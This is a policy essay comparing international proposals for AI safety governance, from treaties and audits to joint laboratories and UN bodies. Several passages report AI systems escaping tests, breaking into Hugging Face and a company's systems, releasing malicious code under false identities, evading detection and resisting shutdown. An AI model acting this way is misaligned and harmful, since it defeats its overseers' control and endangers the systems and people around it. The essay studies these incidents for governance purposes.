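*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and proposes a treaty based on them. Most of the proposals set a training compute threshold above which models need oversight, which members would revise as algorithms improve. The suggested thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Researchers also broadly support having outsiders test the models and check how developers manage risk.

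A deeper disagreement is over whether regulators should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. Luca Righetti assumes the burden would fall on regulators, so he wants tests that would convince politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on developers, as in other high-risk industries, although they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The kind of evidence Righetti wants can go out of date quickly, as the 2026 trial with novices did.

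The other big dispute is about legal form. Some researchers would rather strengthen voluntary codes and existing bodies because they think states would take too long to ratify a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues argue for a treaty that must include the United States and China. Ideally, it would cover every developer whose model crosses the threshold, including militaries, which the certification plan of Trager and colleagues leaves out.

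These developers would face three kinds of audit:

- Model audits would look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Public institutes would carry out at least some of them during development, with access to the model's inner workings.
- Security audits would check whether thieves could take the weights.
- Governance audits would examine how the developer handles risk and whether its staff treat safety as a priority. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing employees.

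Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits. Such audits are well established in other industries and could start before any treaty. OpenAI's security team took up to eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and an auditor who asked how soon staff review the logs of internal agents might have found a weakness that mattered in that case.

AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, approve the timing of the tests and judge the results. The paper is less clear about who could order a pause, because its abstract gives the institutes that authority but its recommendations make states responsible for enforcing one. Under the recommendations, the American institute could find a model unacceptable and the White House could still let training continue.

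The recommendations are also unclear about what happens when a test is inconclusive. They require the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they call for a pause only if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. If the institutes could not tell whether a model was able to escape its operators, the model would not meet the requirement, but the recommendations would not call for a pause. Inconclusive results would be common, because testers cannot yet certify that any model is safe.

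### What the institutes do now

The institutes already have an international network, which governments set up in November 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members renamed it in December 2025 from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates it through its AI Security Institute (AISI).

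In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, draw out a model's best performance, keep logs and make results comparable. Comparability matters because small choices in testing can greatly change a score. For example, a model that solves a hacking task on 20 per cent of its attempts will usually fail if an institute allows one attempt, but will succeed at least once about 89 per cent of the time if the institute allows ten.

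The members have not agreed on how to use test scores to make decisions. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several unresolved questions from their earlier talks, including whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, a government has no basis for deciding whether to pause or allow a model that scores 60 per cent on a virology test. Members also had not agreed on how to test a whole system, including an agent's tools, or on how much to publish about dangerous abilities.

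The network shares methods but has no power to inspect a company or stop a training run. Treaty members would also need to trust one another's test results, because an institute may get the access needed for the deepest tests only to models developed in its own country. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so close allies can manage this. China is not in the network. In early 2025 it had no official national institute, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

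### A framework convention with nine possible protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sets out a broader plan. The main treaty would commit its members to beneficial, safe and inclusive AI, and to principles such as keeping joint action in proportion to the danger. It would also create a Conference of the Parties, where all members meet, and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. It would not set limits for any particular model.

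Limits would come in protocols, which states would negotiate and sign one at a time. The paper sketches nine, on subjects such as access to AI tools, sharing the income from AI, concentrations of power, manipulation and military uses. This breadth would give more countries a reason to join, since Kenya, for example, might care most about access and Japan about safety. But the breadth could also let governments spend years on the easier subjects. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour a framework convention, recommend naming the protocols in the main treaty and setting a timeline for negotiating each one.

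Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a protocol on public safety and security, covering misuse and loss of control. It would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each country decides for itself |
| Manageable | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
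| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety methods exist |

A council would make the political decisions, including how much risk to accept in each tier and when to apply sanctions. A scientific commission would estimate the risk from each type of system. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. This division of labour is sensible because governments should answer for how much risk they accept but have no special skill in measuring it. When scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. If estimates for a model ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand, they would use one in a thousand, which would give its developer a reason to pay for better tests.

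Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other industries to decide how much risk to accept. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. That standard may be too loose for AI. If ten developers each ran a risk of one in 10,000 a year for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 per cent. The protocol also concerns harm to the whole world, whereas core damage at a power station can remain a local accident. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model precisely enough to apply such a standard.

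A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere. The paper acknowledges that rivalry between states could make AI development more secretive and harder to control, and that much of the technology for checking compliance is not ready.

### How long the ozone and climate treaties took

Governments addressed both ozone depletion and climate change with a framework convention followed by protocols. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Governments set 1987 as the target date for a protocol on CFCs. In May 1985, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the convention.

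The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to stop using them by 2000. The protocol also lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. An AI protocol would need a similar rule, since its thresholds would go out of date much faster.

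Climate negotiations went far more slowly. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which gave rich countries binding emission targets, in December 1997. Kyoto took effect in February 2005, almost 13 years after governments adopted the convention. The United States never ratified it, China had no target, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

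AI resembles both cases. Only a few companies build frontier models, much as a few made most CFCs, so a protocol would have few firms to regulate. But the two leading countries are rivals, which makes agreement about as hard as it was on climate. Even the ozone timetable might be too slow. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers assume, a training run of a fixed size would achieve about 60 times as much after a delay as long as the one before ozone limits, and more than a million times as much after one as long as Kyoto's. Governments would do better to negotiate the safety protocol alongside the main treaty, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues want them to adopt both as soon as possible.

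### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to all three, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. For example, someone who loses a disability benefit because of an automated assessment should be able to find out enough to contest it. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it judges incompatible with human rights. The convention sets no threshold for that judgment and does not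 require testing of frontier models for biological misuse or loss of control.

These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party chooses whether to cover other companies by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the European Union have chosen to apply the principles, the EU mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

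The convention leaves out much of the most dangerous work. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception could arguably cover a test in which an agent breaks into a health insurance portal, but the convention gives developers no guidance on how to contain the agent.

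Even these modest duties are not yet in force. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The convention will take effect at least three months after these requirements are met.

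### Two proposals from 2026

Sundeep Waslekar and his team at Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in July 2026. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes its five parts:

- an accord defining unacceptable AI, such as systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction or that could escape human control for good;
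- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks;
- an exchange for reporting incidents, near misses and newly found weaknesses;
- an international insurance facility, whose insurers would require strict safety standards before covering a high-risk system;
- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from both the developer and an independent overseer before release.

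The incident exchange is the easiest of these to set up, and it would have suited the Medicare breach well. Insurance seems less promising for catastrophes. An insurer can price the risk of a data leak, but it has no past losses from which to price an engineered pandemic, and it could not pay for one. Under the two-key rule, a model stays unreleased until the overseer agrees, so delay does not favour the developer. However, the rule applies only at release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so OpenAI would not yet have needed the overseer's agreement.

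*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. The articles appeared on the legal website Just Security on 17 and 18 November.

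The first claim is true only if the second is. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 8 and a race between both at 3. A country gets 1 if it holds back alone and 6 if it races alone, because it might still lose control of what it builds. Each country then prefers to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, a country should expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. Good audits could provide that confidence. But if a government values racing alone at 10, it will race whatever its rival does, and audits would help only if violations were penalised.

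### Deciding that a model is too dangerous

All these plans depend on someone deciding that a model has become too dangerous, probably while its developer has a lot of money at stake and its government fears falling behind. The United States made such a decision in June 2026.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide the models to any foreign person without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone.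 The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

The order shows that even a government that generally opposes AI regulation can act within a day, but it does not show that the government acted well. Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the findings from Amazon, which develops its own AI models. Lawyers also disagree about whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export.

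The remedy also fitted the danger poorly. A rule based on nationality does not stop an American from misusing a model, and this one still let American staff run the models internally. The Pentagon had also been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March. The case is therefore weak evidence that the US government would stop a developer it favoured, or pause its whole industry while Chinese companies continued.

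Rasser proposes a permanent American agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose, protection from industry and political pressure, and a path to mutual recognition with allies. This would probably lead to better decisions, but even if China created an equivalent agency, neither government would have much reason to trust the other's decisions.

Better evidence would not settle every case. If a pause costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the pause is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. No existing test can distinguish a risk of one in 5,000 from one of one in 50,000, so experts who accept the same test results could still disagree about whether to pause. The outcome would then depend on who has the burden of proof, which the conditional treaty leaves unclear.

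Before any particular model is in dispute, governments could agree that certain results, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment, automatically start a 30-day pause. Ending the pause early would require a vote of the members. Unlike a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an automatic pause would not need a government willing to make an accusation. It would sometimes stop harmless models, and developers might avoid running tests that could trigger it, so public institutes would have to run those tests. The American and Chinese governments would still have to enforce the pause against their own companies.

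## A joint international laboratory

A government that pauses its own developers may fall behind one that does not. Several proposals would therefore have states build the most dangerous systems together, so that every member would share the results and could wait without falling behind the others. The framework convention described above reserves one of its risk tiers for such a laboratory. More limited plans would pool only safety research or access to finished systems.

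*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but often means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project and a Frontier AI Collaborative, neither of which needs a monopoly. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier systems with the companies that already make them.

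| | MAGIC | AI Safety Project | Frontier AI Collaborative | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | States that sign a treaty | Governments, perhaps with companies and non-profits | Governments and companies | The US government, its allies and companies |
| Staff | Vetted experts from many countries | Leading safety researchers, some of whom keep jobs at AI companies | Its own or contracted developers, with local partners | Mainly engineers from American and allied companies |
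| Security | An isolated site in a neutral country | Limits on who sees which parts of a model | Strict controls on moving weights | American sites guarded by US agencies |
| Users | All members share the benefits, but few see the research | Anyone can use the safety findings | Countries that commercial developers serve badly | The United States first, then licensed bodies in allied countries |

### A monopoly on advanced AI

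MAGIC would be the only place where anyone could legally train a model with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Members would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs and would track advanced chips. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC and explains that a global cap on compute would let the consortium's researchers work without being drawn into a race.

Giving the joint laboratory a monopoly on large training runs would make inspection simpler, because any large run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Under a licensing system, inspectors have to judge whether a large run is safe enough.

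The laboratory would first try to build systems that it could prove safe and that were as capable as existing models, and only then make them more capable. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for such designs, so the wait could be long. In the meantime, the laboratory would build narrow scientific systems, such as ones that find new medicines, and share the results with every member.

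Even successful safety research could be dangerous. A method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger if it leaked. The laboratory would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with members. Kenya, for example, could join the ban and receive a new cancer drug without learning how the laboratory's models worked.

The laboratory would keep its models physically cut off from the internet. This might have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, but a company can isolate its own tests without a treaty or a monopoly.

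Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to their proposal. They suggest starting with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and later turning these into a treaty.

### Safety research and shared access

The AI Safety Project would have its own compute and engineers, and would borrow models from developers under contract. Developers would worry about theft, since a researcher might copy the weights or train an imitation on a model's answers. Ho and colleagues point out that much of the work does not need the most sensitive access. Testers can look for dangerous abilities by questioning a model without access to its weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings do need the weights, but can often use an older model. The newest models would still be hard to get if lending were voluntary, as Britain's institute found when Anthropic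 declined to submit one in September 2026.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would resemble Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. The Collaborative could pay a developer for a model that works well in Swahili, or build one itself. Governments could also offer access to its models as a reward for accepting safety rules. Defence is one promising use. For example, a Kenyan power company could use a model to find flaws in its own software before an attacker did.

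But an attacker could use the same model to find flaws. The Collaborative could keep the weights on its own servers and check who uses them, but every restriction would exclude some of the people the Collaborative was meant to serve. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for countries that lack computing infrastructure and trained staff.

### A partnership led by the United States

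Belfield proposes a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company builds the aircraft with money and parts from allied countries. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train one frontier model as a trial. If the trial worked, the partners would pay for a larger data centre and a larger model, then decide every year or two whether to continue. Users in member countries could query a centrally hosted model, or licensed companies and agencies could receive the weights, supervised by the inspection agency that Belfield also proposes.

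The main reason for countries to share a laboratory is cost. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP may be possible by 2030 and would take tens of millions of H100-class chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies also supply essential chips, machines and researchers.

Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely American one on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgement and leave out a joint project with China, which Belfield considers neither feasible nor desirable.

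The US government would make the decisions, while allies and companies could object or withdraw. The ability to object or withdraw gives allies little protection, because the data centres that train each new model would be in the United States. An ally that withdrew might keep an older model but could lose access to the next one. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, and the United States refused them access to the bomb after the war. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkish factories were making parts for the aircraft.

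### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own dangerous nuclear technology. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan in March that David Lilienthal and other advisers had drafted. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could carry out safer nuclear work under licence. As with MAGIC, inspectors would not have to prove what a secret plant was for, because its existence would break the rules. The report also recommended spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that no government would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

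Baruch added penalties, which members would agree on in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. He left the severity of the penalties to the members but wanted punishment to be swift and certain. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender.

Disagreement over whether controls or disarmament should come first was a serious obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, proposed banning them first and destroying existing ones within three months. It also refused to give up its veto in a body where the United States had more friends, or to let foreigners run part of its industry. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with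 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, blame the failure on excessive secrecy and American domestic politics as well as Soviet resistance. They still see the late 1940s as evidence that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable.

Belfield's partnership would openly preserve an American lead, which the Soviet Union suspected was Baruch's hidden aim. MAGIC could avoid that objection if China helped to found it, but the United States and China would still have to agree on which of them would stop its own advanced AI development first. They would also have to hand over or delete the weights of their best models, and neither could be sure that the other had kept no copy.

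### Why CERN is a poor guide

Supporters often call a joint laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics centre near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. CERN's members share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Belfield thinks this part of the comparison fits because the cost of frontier AI is rising.

The comparison with CERN is weaker in other respects. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Discoveries about the Higgs boson don't give any country a weapon, so rivals can safely work together. Frontier AI has obvious military uses, and a spy could copy a model's weights but could not steal a particle accelerator. Politics has still affected CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine. CERN is a reasonable template for safety research that everyone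 can publish, but not for building the most capable AI systems.

### Whether pooling would end the race

Pooling development ends competition only among the developers that join. Suppose three American companies have equally good models and China is six months behind. If the companies merge their work, they no longer have to race one another, but they can spend only six months on extra safety tests before China catches up. The Safety Project and the Collaborative would leave even these companies competing, because each would keep developing its own models.

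Belfield expects the partnership's lead to be large enough to leave time for safety, and argues that China would fear the partnership less than a purely American project. Planning a surprise attack in secret would be hard with so many partners. The partnership would also have to tell its members when a training run was due and how risky it was, and could show China an edited version of these reports. The reports might be useful, but China has little reason to believe that allies without a vote could restrain Washington. By Belfield's own account, a country that expects to lose can submit, negotiate or threaten force, and excluding China from the best chips makes a threat of force more likely.

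Better safety research does not necessarily slow a race either. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers respond by releasing immature systems sooner. MAGIC addresses racing better than the other designs, but it does so through its ban rather than its laboratory. If China and the United States could enforce that ban, they would already have solved most of the problem the laboratory is meant to solve.

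### Theft and the concentration of power

Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging of the spies, was a British citizen, but several others were American, so excluding allies would not have stopped the leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues nonetheless cite the project as proof that a government can keep a secret, since it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that even with security like the bomb project's, important AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

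A single laboratory could still be safer than several companies. If each of four companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34 per cent. One laboratory would be an improvement if its chance were lower than that, but it would probably attract more spies, and its models might be more dangerous to lose. The Safety Project would instead increase the risk of loss, since each borrowed model would be a second copy to protect.

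Security against foreign governments would also restrict researchers' lives in ways that many good researchers would refuse to accept. Belfield describes windowless offices, a ban on personal devices, limits on travel, and vetters who ask about money, sex and drugs. MAGIC would also punish leaks with prison and bar former staff from similar work elsewhere.

Whoever controlled the only frontier laboratory would have enormous power. Belfield acknowledges that the partnership might reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to one, though rising costs are already concentrating the industry. Belfield wants Congress and the courts to oversee the partnership, but they would protect Americans better than they would protect Canadians or Japanese. A monopoly could also commit everyone to the same technical mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories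 to allow different approaches, but each additional laboratory would be another target for theft.

A host government might also seize the laboratory. Belfield hopes to see the development of chips that run only when several governments approve. These would stop the host from using the site without the others' approval, but the host could still take the model weights and run them elsewhere.

### What companies would give up

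Belfield rejects nationalisation because buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition. Technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in 2024, so cutting them off from frontier AI could damage the whole stock market.

The partnership would instead let companies profit from its models. Once it had shown that it worked, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. Companies that stayed out could still buy the previous generation and train smaller models. Belfield says this would not be a ban on private development, but losing access to the best chips would affect a company in much the same way.

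The F-35 comparison is weakest on companies' incentives to join. Only governments buy stealth fighters, so a manufacturer has to accept their terms. AI companies have commercial customers and can finance their own data centres, so they would have little reason to join unless costs outgrew their budgets or the government forced them. They would have to give up more under MAGIC, because its members would shut down the companies' frontier work altogether, and the proposal doesn't mention compensation. The Safety Project would be the easiest for companies to accept, because it would leave their business intact.

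### Europe's new laboratory

European governments have come closest to funding a joint laboratory, but mainly to compete. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), an announcement from the French president's office, describes a non-profit laboratory based on open science, with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, and that the founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

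The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips match the H100 and run at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, roughly seven times the estimate for training GPT-4. The training run that Belfield thinks possible by 2030 would use about 1,400 times that yearly total.

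The founders intend to keep supporting Europe's existing AI companies and hope that the laboratory will lead to new ones. They do not ask anyone to stop developing AI. The initiative's commitment to open science would suit the Safety Project but conflicts with the secrecy that MAGIC requires. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that eight companies made a separate pledge to speed up European AI at a Paris conference, which President Macron closed by saying he was convinced that "we can win this race".

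## The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A joint laboratory would require a few rich states to pool money, chips and secrets, whereas the United Nations can ask much less of each of its 193 members. In 2026 its General Assembly, where every member has one vote, appointed scientists to assess AI. That year its Security Council, which can issue binding orders, discussed whether the most advanced systems endanger peace. China meanwhile founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's September debate, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

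### How the climate panel reaches its findings

People who want a scientific body for AI usually have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses the authors. The authors assess published studies and do no new research for the report. They send drafts to outside experts and governments and respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 studies and responded to about 78,000 comments.

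The authors also follow fixed rules for expressing doubt. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. So a minister who reads that heavy rain will "very likely" increase knows roughly how sure the scientists are.

Governments then meet the authors and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. A government such as Saudi Arabia can object to a sentence, and the authors can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. This process makes the text cautious, but a government cannot easily disown findings it has approved. It can still resist using them. In December 2018, for example, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" a report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

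The IPCC's process is too slow for AI. Its sixth round of reports began in 2015 and ended on 20 March 2023. An AI panel on the same schedule would have begun before the transformer existed and finished six days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese members.

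Each year the panel must produce a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel could say how well a test predicts biological misuse, but it could not tell South Korea to require the test. It can also write shorter briefs on single subjects. Its mandate excludes military AI.

The panel resembles the older International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel.

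| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau of scientists, mostly from government nominees | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The panel | The chair and writers, after comments from government nominees |
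| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Timing | A full set of reports every five to eight years | A yearly report and occasional briefs | A yearly report and occasional updates |

The Safety Report came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The first edition described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on weak evidence may impose rules that prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may let the harm come first. The second edition found that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

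The Safety Report is more specialised in severe risks than the UN panel, which also has to cover jobs, education and much else. But the panel has a better claim to be heard by governments that had no part in the Bletchley summit. It also presents its findings directly to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can take part. Bengio leads both, which should prevent needless contradictions but also gives one scientist's judgement a great deal of weight.

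The panel has been quick so far. It had findings ready for the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, including that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. In September, about two months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, it published a brief on agents that act against their instructions, which covered the intrusion in detail. The panel can work this quickly because it doesn't have to negotiate each line with governments. The drawback is that governments never committed themselves to the findings, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

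The UN panel's limited access to evidence is a bigger problem. Climate scientists can measure air temperature without an oil company's permission, but the panel has no right to see the logs of a company's undisclosed tests. It could describe the July intrusion because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published accounts of it. Better science would help governments decide what to do about known dangers, but the panel would need companies or governments to report undisclosed ones.

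### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, members already disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called the meeting.

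According to the Center on International Cooperation, France justified the Security Council's involvement in AI by arguing, among other things, that the technology gives more people access to knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This argument fits the Council's past work, since Resolution 1540 already deals with private groups that seek chemical or biological weapons.

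The other argument was about loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, set it out in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the summer's incidents at OpenAI and similar ones at Anthropic, in which versions of its Claude model entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

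None of these incidents came close to causing a conflict between states, so this second argument depends on what a worse incident could do. If an American agent escaped from a test and shut down part of China's electricity grid, Chinese officials would not know at first whether it was an accident or an attack, and might retaliate before they found out. The risk of retaliation is a stronger reason for the Council to be involved than the danger of the software alone.

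Bengio told the Council that companies' AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. According to Xinhua, he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements that promote AI designed to be safe from the start. He also said frontier developers should need a licence.

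Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. Stanciuc quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that a company can slow down, but one that did so alone would lose customers and investors to the others. His proposal for licences, which would apply to every developer, is therefore more promising than his appeal to the companies' sense of responsibility.

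Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI could adopt this rule without the Council, but its own test models had escaped two months earlier. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to share newly found weaknesses. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

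All four invited speakers wanted better reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a notification system alongside his proposed ban on AI-aided biological weapons. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share complete agent traces, the records of every step an agent took. These would let the UN panel and other researchers check a company's account. They could also show criminals how an attack worked, so a company would need to fix the weaknesses first and might have to remove some details.

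A common definition of an incident matters. If an agent reaches the internet from a closed test but breaks into nothing, one company may count this as an incident and another may not. The company with the stricter definition would then look more dangerous because it reported more honestly.

### The American and Chinese positions

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, says China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to cooperate and to give development and security equal weight.

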